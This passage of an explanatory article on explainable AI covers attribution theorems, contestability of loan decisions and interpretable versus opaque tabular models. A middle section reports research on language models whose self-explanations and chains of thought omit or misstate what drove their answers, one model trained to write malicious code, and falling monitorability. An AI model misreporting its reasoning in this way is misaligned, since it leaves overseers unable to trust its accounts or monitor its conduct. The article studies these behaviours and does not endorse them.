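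| Income | Score under model A | Score under model B |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 (baseline) | 30 | 30 |
| 28,000 | 38 | 50 |
| 34,000 (applicant) | 44 | 44 |
| 35,000 | 45 | 43 |
| 40,000 | 50 | 38 |
| Attribution to income | +14 | +14 |

Completeness requires the attribution to equal 44 − 30 = +14 under both models. The applicant gets the loan under model A if her income rises to 40,000, but under model B a rise moves her further from approval. Because +14 is correct for both models, nobody could use it to tell them apart.

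The proof generalises this trick by showing that, for any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution, some model has both. Suppose someone sees only the attribution and guesses whether the score rises or falls with income. Let R be the probability of a correct guess on the rising model where the guesser does worst, and let F be the same probability for falling models. Then R + F ≤ 1 for every guessing rule, so no rule can achieve a higher total than tossing a coin, which gives ½ + ½.

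This is a worst-case result, so it leaves open whether models trained in practice behave like model B. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the problem is common. One is a calculation for simple curves of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn from a normal distribution. With a suitable baseline, the attribution at x = 1 has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of these curves. One example is f(x) = x² − x with a baseline split evenly between −0.8 and 0.8. The output at x = 1 is 0 and the average output over the baseline is 0.64, so the attribution is −0.64, even though the curve is rising at that point.

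The other evidence is experimental. For each of eight datasets, the researchers trained ten neural networks, took 20 cases, and moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as a tenth of its range. They then checked whether attributions predicted which direction would increase the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than random guessing. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on simple tables of data, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image result seems less worrying, because each feature was a single pixel and hardly anybody needs to know what happens if one pixel gets brighter.

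*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) goes further and argues that ordinary attributions fail even for extremely simple functions if a single group of features is correlated. It proposes giving the whole group one number. For the previous section's combination model, which penalises debt and a late payment much more heavily when they occur together, a lender could report "−45 for debt and a late payment together" instead of splitting the penalty.

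Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, asked a broader question: does an explanation tell people anything substantial about the model that they could not get from its output? They start with all the functions f that the model could be, given what people already know about it. Some of these give the observed output for this case, and fewer still would also produce the observed explanation. Günther and colleagues call the explanation *informative* if

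Rad(F_explain) < Rad(F_predict)

where F_predict is the set of functions that match the output, F_explain is the set that match the explanation as well, and Rad is the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well the functions in a set can fit random noise. It isn't enough to rule out some functions. The remaining ones must also be less flexible as a group.

Suppose our applicant knows only that the model is a smooth curve and that her score is 44. If the lender adds that the curve rises at a rate of one point per 1,000 of income at her position, this excludes many curves. But the others can still turn sharply just above her income, so she knows almost nothing about her score at 35,000. If she also knew that the curve bends very little, the slope would be a good guide. Their main results follow this pattern. (*Anchors*, in the last row, are short rules under which similar cases nearly always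 get the same decision.)

| Explanation | Uninformative if all one knows is that the model is | Informative if the model is also |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | a differentiable function | nearly flat, with little curvature |
| Counterfactual | a differentiable function | limited in how fast its output can change |
| SHAP or anchors | a decision tree | a tree of small depth |

Developers can also make an explanation informative by stating the region around the case where the explanation holds. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) develops this idea by supplementing SHAP values and counterfactuals with a card that includes information such as a counterfactual's "region of stability".

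Counterfactuals are meaningful even without such additions, so Günther and colleagues go too far in concluding that current local explanations are meaningless without them. If a lender tells our applicant that it would have approved the same file with debt of 10,000, this is true of that file however the model behaves on others, and it answers her question. But she can't infer how the lender would treat a file that also differs in some other way, as hers probably will in six months.

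Changes in the population cause a similar problem for summaries of whole models. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) proves that no single simplified explanation stays faithful under every distribution of cases. For example, the rule "the lender approves people who owe 10,000 or less" is wrong about the scorecard only for people with little debt, a low income and a late payment. The rule predicts 98 per cent of decisions correctly if 2 in 100 applicants fit that description, but only 80 per cent if a recession raises the number to 20 in 100, although the scorecard is unchanged. The paper recommends using a collection of explanations, which would help here if a second one mentioned late payments.

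### Can an explanation show that a decision was wrong?

An explanation that describes the model perfectly may still be no use to an applicant who thinks the model is wrong about her. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, three researchers in Germany, studied what common methods can contribute to such a dispute. They compare the lender's decision with two standards. A decision is *normatively correct* if it matches the fact the lender cares about, so the lender approves exactly those who would repay. It is *epistemically correct* if it follows from the true probability:

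approve if p(x) > τ

Here p(x) is the true probability that people with features x repay, and τ is the risk threshold the lender has chosen. The lender actually tests whether p̂(x̃) > τ, where p̂ is the model's estimate and x̃ is what the file records. So the lender can go wrong because the model is inaccurate or because the file is. Even when the decision is epistemically correct, the lender will sometimes refuse a person who would have repaid.

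Legal scholars had suggested that people could detect errors by comparing explanations with their own intuitions. Freiesleben and colleagues assumed that those intuitions are right and examined what follows for three methods.

The relevant intuition for *counterfactuals* is that similar people should get the same decision. Suppose the lender refuses someone who owes 10,050 but would have approved her if she owed 10,000. If both cases deserve the same decision, one decision is wrong, but the mistake may be the approval.

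With *LIME*, people can use intuition to check the direction of a factor's effect. If LIME shows that more debt raises the estimated chance of repayment, and its simple model fits well enough, the estimate must be wrong for this applicant or similar ones. The decision for this applicant can still be correct, because an error in the estimate doesn't always move it across the threshold.

*Anchors* rely on the intuition that some facts are a sufficient reason for a decision. Suppose an anchor shows that the model refuses loans to 95 per cent of similar people who have a late payment, but everyone agrees that an income above 100,000 should be enough to get a loan. If more than 5 per cent of the similar people have both a late payment and an income above 100,000, the model must wrongly refuse at least one of them, though not necessarily the applicant.

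In each case, the conflict proves there is an error somewhere in the neighbourhood. Most models make errors somewhere, so this gives the lender little reason to reverse a particular decision. The theorems do not cover Shapley values. A footnote dismisses one version for relying on predictions far from the person's own case.

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that they think should overturn a decision. The simplest is evidence of an error in the file. Our applicant's file records a debt of 12,000, although she has already repaid 3,000. Every method discussed so far would correctly show that the debt lowered her score, but none would show that the figure was out of date. If she can see the figure and run the model with 9,000 instead, she can show that she qualifies under the lender's own rule. Another kind is information that the model never considered, such as the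 dated drafts a student might produce after software flags her work as cheating.

The remaining kind is *predictive multiplicity*, which occurs when equally good models produce different decisions about the same person. Suppose the lender's training process could have produced any of 100 equally well-supported models, of which 70 refuse the applicant and 30 approve her. Whichever decision is epistemically correct, at least 30 of the models are wrong, so a lender that picked one at random had at least a 30 per cent chance of making a mistake. This is weaker evidence than a wrong entry, because it concerns the chance of error before the lender picks a model. If refusing her is correct, the 30 models that would have approved her are the ones in error. Still, a lender that knows about the split can hardly claim that the data determined the decision.

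*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) similarly calls counterfactuals an inefficient way to find errors in data or computation. It suggests letting people test a limited number of altered files of their own. Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend querying the model repeatedly, because someone with a precisely defined question can often answer it by running the relevant cases. In our table of incomes, one query at 35,000 is enough to tell model A from model B.

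### What attributions do get right

Defenders of feature attribution can accept the theorems and reply that critics expect something the methods were never meant to provide. An attribution correctly divides the gap between a score and a baseline among the features. For linear models, it also recovers the effect of each feature.

Developers can also use attributions to catch mistakes. *Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026) says they enable diagnostics, sanity checks and the detection of *leakage*, meaning information in the training data that won't be available or meaningful when the model is used. Suppose the rows in a lender's data file are numbered and the borrowers who defaulted come last. A model may learn to predict default from the row number, and a large attribution to that column would reveal the problem. The developer can spot it without knowing which way the score would move if the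 row number rose by one. However, the paper also says that knowing which features matter doesn't reveal the shape of the decision function.

The row number also shows which inferences are safe. If a program varies the features independently and calculates exact Shapley values, a feature that the model ignores always gets zero. So a nonzero value proves that the model uses the feature somewhere, but a zero doesn't prove that the model ignores it, because positive and negative effects can cancel out. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials whose researchers nonetheless took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the overall survival results.

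*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews known flaws of SHAP and proposes "corrected SHAP scores" based on a logical definition of explanation. One way to compute such scores is to give each set of the applicant's features a value of 1 if it guarantees the decision, whatever the other features are, and 0 otherwise. Shapley's rule then divides the credit among the features. On the scorecard, our applicant's debt guarantees her refusal by itself, so it gets 1 and the late payment gets 0. Under the combination model, only the debt and the late payment together guarantee refusal, so each gets ½. The corrected scores thus clearly distinguish the two models, which ordinary SHAP values barely did. But deciding whether a set of features guarantees the output is computationally hard for neural networks, so corrected scores are easiest to compute for simpler models, which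 need them least.

### When the system explains itself

People can ask a language model for its reasons. If a bank's model recommends refusing a loan and the loan officer asks why, it will write a fluent answer. The model produces this answer as it produces all its text, by repeatedly predicting the next *token* (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. No separate log records which calculations led to the recommendation, and nothing in the procedure forces the answer to match those calculations. A model trained on thousands of refusal letters can write a typical reason for a refusal even if something else caused this one.

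In 2025, Anthropic published a study that traced how one of its Claude models added 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, which is to add the ones, carry the one and add the tens. That explanation is plausible and the method gives the right sum, but it is not the procedure the researchers found. The model had presumably learned to add and to explain addition from different parts of its training data.

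This sum shows that a correct answer and a valid method in the explanation are no evidence that the model used that method, but a single example doesn't show how often such mismatches occur.

### What tracing the computation can establish

The researchers had to look inside the network to find the mismatch. This is difficult because, as discussed earlier, a network's units take part in many concepts and have no labels. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, introduced the *Jacobian lens*, a way to attach words to a model's internal activity.

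A language model processes each token through a series of layers, and between the layers it holds a long list of numbers, called the *residual stream*. Suppose we nudge these numbers slightly at layer ℓ. The nudge passes through the later layers and changes how likely the model is to write each word, now or later in the text. The lens averages this effect over many positions and a thousand varied prompts:

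J_ℓ = E [ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ]

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is its final state at the same or a later position t′. Multiplying the activity in a particular case by J_ℓ, then applying the model's usual last step, gives a score for every word in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are those that this activity generally makes the model likely to write. The averaging matters because it captures this general effect, regardless of how the current prompt uses the activity.

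The words shown by the lens can reveal steps that the output leaves out. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" as the model counted, though neither word was in the prompt or the answer. When the model read code with a bug, the lens showed that the model had recognised the bug. In a model they had trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

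A list of suggestive words, like a saliency map that looks right, could be a coincidence. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also tested the effect of changing the activity, the same kind of test as removing a feature from a loan application. When they suppressed the part of the activity that the lens describes, the model still wrote fluently and parsed its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. This is evidence that the model uses these representations, at least for some tasks.

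The lens gives much less than a full account of a decision. Apart from some extensions, it finds only concepts that fit into one token, and Gurnee and colleagues believe it captures the underlying structure only approximately and incompletely. In roughly the first third of the layers, its output is mostly unreadable. Most of what the model represents lies outside what the lens describes. The two calculations behind 36 + 59 might well lie outside it too, since they never appeared in the model's output. If "postcode" appears in the lens while a model assesses a loan, an auditor has a good reason to investigate and can test the suspicion by intervening. Even if it doesn't appear, the model may have used the postcode in a form that the lens misses.

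The paper also suggests that a model's statements about itself have some value. Gurnee and colleagues found that the representations a model can put into words are ones it reasons with, and that training a model to state ethical principles when interrupted improved its behaviour when it was not interrupted. Self-descriptions may therefore be right about some kinds of processing and wrong about others, such as arithmetic, but nobody can yet tell which descriptions are right just by reading them.

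### Chain of thought as evidence

Many current models generate intermediate reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before they answer. This reasoning should be better evidence of how the model reached its answer than an explanation given afterwards, because it becomes part of the model's input and can influence the answer. But other things can also influence the answer without appearing in the text.

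In 2025, Anthropic's researchers tested whether a model's chain of thought mentions hints that influence its answers. They gave the model a multiple-choice question twice, once unchanged and once with a hint to a particular answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured it. When the model switched to the hinted answer, probably because of the hint, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in about 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. *Lie to Me* (2026) also reports the figure for DeepSeek-R1.

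When *Lie to Me* repeated the test, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hints in 74.8 per cent of cases, 36 points more than in the original test. The paper gives three likely reasons for the gap: its hints were more explicit, the developer may have updated the model in the meantime, and the judge (another language model) accepted a broader range of statements as an acknowledgement. Because the results differ so much for nominally the same model, nobody should quote either rate as a fixed property of it. In both studies, the model often left out a hint that had changed its answer, and even the higher rate implies about one omission in four.

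*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention the cues that influence them significantly more often than older kinds of model without reasoning training. It hypothesizes that using fixed rules to reward models for correct answers encourages faithful reasoning.

Newer models have not continued steadily in that direction. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) for GPT-6 Astra stated that the model's monitorability, meaning how well people can detect its conduct from its reasoning, was lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune (2026) reported that part of Astra's reasoning is not in natural language, though OpenAI researchers objected that the first press report had caused undue alarm.

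A chain of thought is therefore better evidence that a model used a factor it mentions than that it ignored a factor it omits. If a bank's model writes that it is marking an applicant down for her postcode, the bank should investigate. If the model never mentions the postcode, the bank has learned little about whether it affected the recommendation, and would do better to run the same application with different postcodes and compare the results.

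## Does a system have to perform worse to be understandable?

A lender that doubts the explanations of its opaque model could switch to a model that people can read directly, such as the loan scorecard. Researchers disagree about how much accuracy the lender would lose by switching.

### The case for a trade-off, and Rudin's case against it

In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, the statistician Leo Breiman (2001) gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and gave random forests, which combine the votes of many trees, an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. He concluded that accuracy generally requires more complex methods. DARPA charted the same relation for its explainable AI (XAI) programme, placing deep learning at the accurate but opaque end and decision trees at the less accurate but more interpretable end. In *Explainability Versus Accuracy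 of Machine Learning Models*, Hammann and Wouters (2025) adapt a later version of this chart and hold that a trade-off remains even when a complex model comes with added explanations.

The chart assumes that the models people can follow are a small part of all possible models. The best model may lie outside that part, and restricting the search never leads to a better one. Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, add that large models produced many of the field's breakthroughs in vision, speech, language and games. They claim only that for *some* real-world tasks, increasing a model's performance necessarily makes it less explainable, and vice versa.

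Cynthia Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, called it a myth that accuracy must be traded for interpretability, and pointed out that DARPA's chart did not come from any data. Her claim concerns structured data, meaning tables with easily understood columns, such as income or number of late payments. For such data, she argued, logistic regression or a short list of rules often predicts about as well as a neural network once the features are well prepared. An interpretable model may even end up more accurate, because people who can see what it does will notice faults in the data, fix them and retrain it.

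Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. A program searched for the best short list of rules and found this one, which predicts an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20;
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences;
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

It predicts no arrest for everyone else. These rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, which can use more than a hundred facts about a person.

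Crook and colleagues are right if even one task has a trade-off between performance and understandability, while Rudin says there is often no trade-off for tabular data. Both can be true, so a more useful question is how large the performance gap is and on which tasks it occurs.

### What a restriction costs and what it saves

Suppose a lender allows only models from some class F, such as scorecards. Let L(f) be the error that model f makes on new applicants, and L\* the lowest error that any rule could achieve. Let f_F be the best model in the class, and f̂ the one that training picks from the lender's limited data. Then

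L(f̂) − L\* = [ L(f_F) − L\* ] + [ L(f̂) − L(f_F) ]

The first bracket is the *approximation error*, the extra error from excluding better models. The second is the *estimation error*, the extra error from choosing a model with too little data. Using a smaller class can raise the approximation error but never lower it. It often lowers the estimation error, because fewer bad models can look good by chance.

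A standard result shows the size of this effect. If the class contains m models and training picks the one with the fewest errors on n past cases, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimation error is at most

√( 2 ln(2m/δ) / n )

A lender might have 20 yes-or-no features for each of 10,000 past borrowers. If a scorecard gives each feature a whole number of points from −10 to 10 and uses one of 21 thresholds, there are 21²¹ possible scorecards. With 95 per cent probability, training produces one whose error rate is at most 12 percentage points higher than that of the best scorecard. If the lender allows every possible rule, there are 2 to the power of 1,048,576 of them, and the same formula gives a bound of 1,200 percentage points, which guarantees nothing.

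Such guarantees are very pessimistic. Crook and colleagues point to theoretical work suggesting that neural networks often don't overfit, even when they have more parameters than training examples. So the formula explains how a simple model can outperform a complex one, but doesn't show that it will. It also suggests that a simple model should do relatively better when data are scarce, because the estimation error shrinks as n grows while the approximation error stays the same.

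### Why a good simple model may exist

Often many different models predict about equally well. The *Rashomon set* contains all models in a class whose error on the data is within a small margin θ of the best:

R(F, θ) = { f ∈ F : L̂(f) ≤ L̂(f̂) + θ }

L̂ is the error on the available data. Breiman took the name from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. His example was choosing five variables out of 30 for a regression. There are about 140,000 ways to do this, and many may fit almost equally well but differ in which variables seem to matter.

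Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, argued that a large Rashomon set probably contains a simple model. A small set may fall in a gap between simple models, but a large one is less likely to. This requires the simple models to be spread widely enough among all models that every region of good models is near at least one simple model.

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, explained why these sets of nearly equally good models might be large for loans, medicine and criminal justice. Outcomes in these fields depend partly on chance, since a careful borrower may lose her job. This noise makes training results vary more from one sample to the next, which reduces complex models' performance on new cases the most. Analysts who check their models on held-out data therefore move to a simpler class,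 in which a larger share of the models is nearly as good as the best.

A simple calculation supports this. Suppose that, without chance events, one model would be wrong about 5 per cent of borrowers and a simpler one about 10 per cent. If chance then reverses each outcome with probability ρ, a model with error e has an error of ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e. With ρ = 0.3, the two models are wrong 32 and 34 per cent of the time. The gap has shrunk from 5 points to 2, although neither model has improved, and the simpler model would now be in a Rashomon set with a margin of 3 points.

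*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey by Rudin and co-authors, says it might seem magical that so many datasets have simple and accurate models. The theory makes this less mysterious but doesn't guarantee such a model for a particular dataset, so a lender has to train the simple models and compare them. The Rashomon set also depends on the class F, so if every model in F is poor, the set will contain only poor models.

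### Types of interpretable model

The choice is wider than scorecards and trees.

| Type | How it reaches an output | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model or scorecard | Adds up fixed points | Misses bends and interactions |
| Decision tree or rule list | Follows if-then questions | Becomes unreadable as it grows |
| Generalised additive model | Adds up one curve per feature | A reader has many curves to study |
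| Symbolic regression | Calculates a formula found by searching through many | The search is slow |
| Nearest neighbours | Averages the outcomes of similar past cases | Somebody has to define "similar" |

*Generalised additive models*, or GAMs, are central to this debate. A GAM has the form

g(E[y]) = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

where E[y] is the expected outcome, g is a fixed transformation such as the logarithm of the odds, and each f is a curve that training finds. The old credit scorecard whose points for length of residence first fell and then rose again has exactly this shape. A linear model cannot reproduce it, but a reader can still see it on one small chart.

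A plain GAM can't represent the combination model from the earlier sections, because that model's penalty for a late payment depends on the applicant's debt. Representing it requires an additional term, f(debt, late payment). The *explainable boosting machine*, or EBM, is a GAM that can include such terms. It builds each curve from many tiny trees that use only one feature, then adds terms for the pairs of features that most improve the fit. Each term has a readable chart. An EBM with 30 features is easier to take apart than to simulate, because few people could work out a score in their heads.

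### What the comparisons found

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared seven kinds of GAM with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They tuned every model extensively, over 68,500 runs, and concluded that there is no strict trade-off for tabular data. This supports Rudin, although it allows for a performance gap on some datasets.

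Sofie Goethals and colleagues had earlier tested models on nearly 100 classification datasets, including ones on pricing, medical diagnosis and bankruptcy. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, a more explainable model lost no accuracy on almost 70 per cent of the datasets but was less accurate on the rest.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* covers far more data, but compares interpretable methods only with each other. It uses 137 datasets where the task is to predict a number (*regression*) and 79 where it is to choose between two classes (*classification*). Its headline count of sixteen methods is nine for regression plus seven for classification, with four methods counted twice. EBMs and symbolic regression did best at regression. The classification methods had no stable ranking, and characteristics such as dataset size did not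 reliably indicate which one to choose. A lender deciding whether to approve applicants should therefore try several interpretable models.

The same study found that methods that explicitly search for a small model take much longer to train, which it calls an "interpretability tax". For example, one of them looks for a provably optimal small tree, while ordinary tree software only picks the best next question at each step. A lender that retrains its model twice a year can probably accept the longer training time.

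### How foundation models changed the comparison

When Rudin wrote her paper, the strongest models for tables were mostly large collections of decision trees. Since then, researchers have developed *tabular foundation models*, neural networks trained on millions of artificial tables before they are used on real ones. They can predict the outcome of a new case from a table of past cases without further training. Their layers of attention make them at least as hard to follow as other large networks.

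Much of the evidence on them comes from *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that its maintainers keep updating. *TabArena* examined 1,053 datasets from earlier research and kept only 51, after removing duplicates, artificial data and tasks that nobody needs to solve. It started with 16 models, including the EBM and a linear model. It ranks models by Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead means an expected ten wins for every loss.

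*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the October 2026 rankings for BeyondArena, a larger collection that also tests whether models trained on old data predict later cases. These are some of the ratings, using the best version of each model.

| Model | Elo, 98 classification datasets | Elo, 44 regression datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model, in first place) | 1,405 | 1,498 |
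| CatBoost (many trees) | 1,169 | 1,182 |
| Random forest | 962 | 924 |
| Linear model | 949 | 793 |

By these ratings, the leading foundation model should beat the linear model on about 93 per cent of classification datasets and 98 per cent of regression datasets. Elo counts wins but ignores their size, so a model can rank far below another while making only slightly more errors. The ranking therefore includes another measure, *improvability*, which *TabPFN-3* (2026) defines as the percentage by which the best model's error on a dataset is lower than the given model's error. The linear model's improvability averages 31 per cent in classification. If its error were 20 per cent, the best model's would be about 14 per cent, which is a substantial difference.

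But none of the 41 entries in the ranking is a GAM, and linear models are the weakest type of interpretable model for many tabular datasets. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) does include the EBM. The table shows the average percentage of correct classifications on four collections of datasets, with the foundation model TabICLv2 in the last column.

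| Collection (datasets) | Logistic regression | EBM | CatBoost | TabICLv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 (69) | 76.4 | 84.0 | 84.9 | 87.2 |
| TabArena-Lite (38) | 80.6 | 86.5 | 86.6 | 88.0 |
| TALENT (181) | 73.8 | 77.9 | 79.9 | 83.0 |
| BeyondArena (98) | 78.0 | 82.5 | 82.4 | 83.9 |

The EBM nearly matches CatBoost on three of the collections, so Rudin's claim holds up quite well against the kind of opaque model she had in mind. The EBM scores 1.4 to 5.1 percentage points lower than the foundation model. The gap looks wider when the task is to predict a number. On 119 regression datasets, the EBM's typical error was about 25 per cent larger than TabICLv2's.

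Eisenberg and colleagues trained the classifiers on at most 1,600 cases each. That should favour simple models over CatBoost, for the reason given above, and a bank with a million past loans might see a wider gap. On the other hand, Erickson and colleagues point out that TabArena takes each dataset as it is, without *feature engineering*, which means constructing better features from the existing ones. Rudin expects interpretable models to catch up through feature engineering, so we can't tell from these rankings whether she is right, though it could help the opaque models too.

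Several researchers have tried to combine the accuracy of foundation models with readable predictions. Eisenberg and colleagues use TabICLv2 to find up to 400 past cases similar to the new one, then use them to adjust a linear model that makes the prediction. Their method came within 0.3 to 1.6 points of TabICLv2. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, make each prediction a weighted average of past outcomes, and report accuracy similar to that of existing foundation models on 55 datasets. When Eisenberg and colleagues ran this method, it was half a point behind TabICLv2 on TabArena-Lite but more than four points behind on CC-18.

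A refused applicant could check the final sum in either method, but she could not find out why the network considered those particular past borrowers similar to her. Eisenberg and colleagues admit that even a feature with a weight of zero may have influenced which cases the network chose. These models are therefore less opaque than a foundation model, but not interpretable in the way a scorecard is.

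### Small gaps, large gaps and no contest

Average scores don't show how much results vary between datasets. *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) reports results for seven datasets. The scores below are macro F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each class, then averages over the classes. A perfect score is 1. XGBoost is a large collection of decision trees.

| Task | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XGBoost |
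|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.716 |
| Customers who leave | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.750 |
| High or low income | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.815 |
| Spam | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.957 |
| Rating of cars | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.974 |
| Type of forest | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.942 |
| Phases of a gesture | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.638 |

In predicting credit risk and which customers will leave, the better simple model is only 0.015 behind XGBoost, but a different simple model is better in each case. A company that tried only logistic regression on the customer data would see a gap of 0.149 and might wrongly conclude that it needed an opaque model.

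For gestures, the gap is 0.19 even with the better simple model. Individual sensor readings of a moving hand carry little information until they are combined. Elhadri and colleagues' network, which scores 0.634 on this task, makes each prediction by summing learned features. They describe these features with short rules where they can find any. On the forest data, however, an average of 115 features are active in each decision, too many for anyone to keep in mind even with short rules.

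This problem is much worse for images. A small colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers, none of which means anything by itself. Crook and colleagues describe how researchers spent decades designing features for images and language by hand, without adequate results, until deep networks learned their own. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, a deep network's five best guesses missed the right label for 15.3 per cent of the pictures, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up, which relied on hand-designed features. In language, scorecards and small decision trees cannot write a coherent paragraph.

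Rudin thinks that even patterns like these could be captured in interpretable form, given enough skill. Crook and colleagues consider this unlikely after so many years of failed attempts. They also point out that people recognise faces and understand sentences effortlessly but can't write down how they do it. If we can't state the features we use, we can hardly build a simple model from them.

*This Looks Like That* (Chaofan Chen, Rudin and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that classifies a bird by comparing parts of its picture, such as the beak or wing, with similar parts of training pictures. It was about as accurate as comparable networks without this step. A birdwatcher can look at the matched parts and disagree, which an ordinary classifier doesn't allow. However, a deep network still determines what counts as similar, so this is better evidence that part of an image model can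 be made readable than that a simple model can replace a deep one.

The kind of task matters more than whether the data began as text or numbers. The spam dataset began as e-mails, but somebody turned each one into 57 measurements, such as how often certain words occur. Logistic regression does quite well on these because a few telltale words are enough to recognise most spam.

### A price that mathematicians can prove

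Benchmarks can't rule out that someone will find a better simple model tomorrow. For one task, mathematicians have proved how much simplicity can cost in the worst case. The task is *clustering*, which means sorting cases into k groups without being told the right answer. In the version called *k-medians*, a program chooses k centres so as to minimise

cost = Σₓ minᵢ ‖x − cᵢ‖₁

The distance from each case x to its nearest centre c is the sum of their differences in every feature, and these distances are added up over all cases. The resulting groups can have awkward boundaries that involve all the features at once.

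*Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering* (Moshkovitz, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2020) studies clustering in which a small decision tree has to define the groups. Each question in this *threshold tree* compares one feature with one number, and each of the k endpoints is a group, so anyone can say why a case belongs to its group. The *price of explainability* is the largest ratio, across all datasets, of the cost of the best such tree to the cost of the best unrestricted grouping.

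Suppose a lender wants to divide 24 borrowers into two groups by their number of loans and number of late payments. Ten borrowers have none of either and ten have four of each. The other four have these records:

| Borrower | Loans | Late payments | Nearer centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 3 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| Ben | 0 | 3 | (0, 0) |
| Carla | 4 | 1 | (4, 4) |
| David | 1 | 4 | (4, 4) |

The best centres are (0, 0) and (4, 4). Each of these four is 3 away from the nearer centre and 5 away from the other, so the best grouping has a total distance of 12. A tree for two groups can contain only one question. The question "More than two loans?" puts Anna and David in the wrong groups and raises the total to 16. The question "Any loans at all?" misplaces only Anna and gives a total of 14, and no other question does better. On these data, the best tree's total distance is therefore 14/12, or about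 1.17, times that of the best grouping.

Gupta, Pittu and colleagues (2023), in *The Price of Explainability for Clustering*, proved that for k-medians the price is never more than

1 + H(k − 1), where H(k − 1) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(k − 1)

A surprisingly crude method achieves this. It starts from the centres of a good unrestricted grouping, then repeatedly draws a feature and a threshold at random, keeping the cut only if it separates centres that are still together. It stops when every centre has its own endpoint. On average over the random draws, the resulting grouping stays within the bound.

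For two groups, the bound is 2. For ten groups, H(9) is about 2.83, so there is always a tree with nine questions whose cost is at most about 3.83 times that of the best unrestricted grouping. Even for 1,000 groups, the bound is only about 8.5.

Gupta and colleagues also proved that, for large k, there are datasets on which every threshold tree has a cost nearly ln k times that of the best grouping. These are worst cases, and the difference can be much smaller, as with the 24 borrowers. A company can calculate both costs on its own data.

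### Do people understand the simpler model better?

All these comparisons assume that scorecards, trees and GAMs are easier to understand, and measure only how well they perform. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues tested this assumption on people in *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022). They trained two interpretable and two opaque types of model on each of two tasks: identifying Portuguese students at risk of failing, and estimating house prices in King County, Washington, so that tax assessors know which houses to inspect. Participants were asked to predict a model's output for a given student or house, and to name the feature that contributed most to an output. The study collected 160 observations for each combination of task and kind of model.

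Bell and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two kinds of model, though participants did best with opaque models, both with and without SHAP explanations. Despite detailed instructions, people who saw the tree diagram often named the question at the top as the most important feature, whether or not it was.

So a simple form doesn't guarantee that people understand a model, which is a problem for treating "interpretable" as a property of the model alone. But the lack of a statistically significant difference doesn't prove that the two kinds of model are equally understandable. The tasks also leave out much of what people need a readable model for. For example, an auditor can read off the scorecard's table whether it bars everyone with debt above 10,000, but she couldn't learn that about an opaque model by correctly guessing a few of its outputs.

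Bell and colleagues also found that the accuracy gap depended on how they measured it. The two kinds of model had similar ordinary accuracy, and the opaque models did better only on measures tailored to the task, such as how many of the students ranked in the top quarter for risk were really at risk. A school that can afford tutors for only a quarter of its students cares most about that last measure.

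### What test accuracy misses

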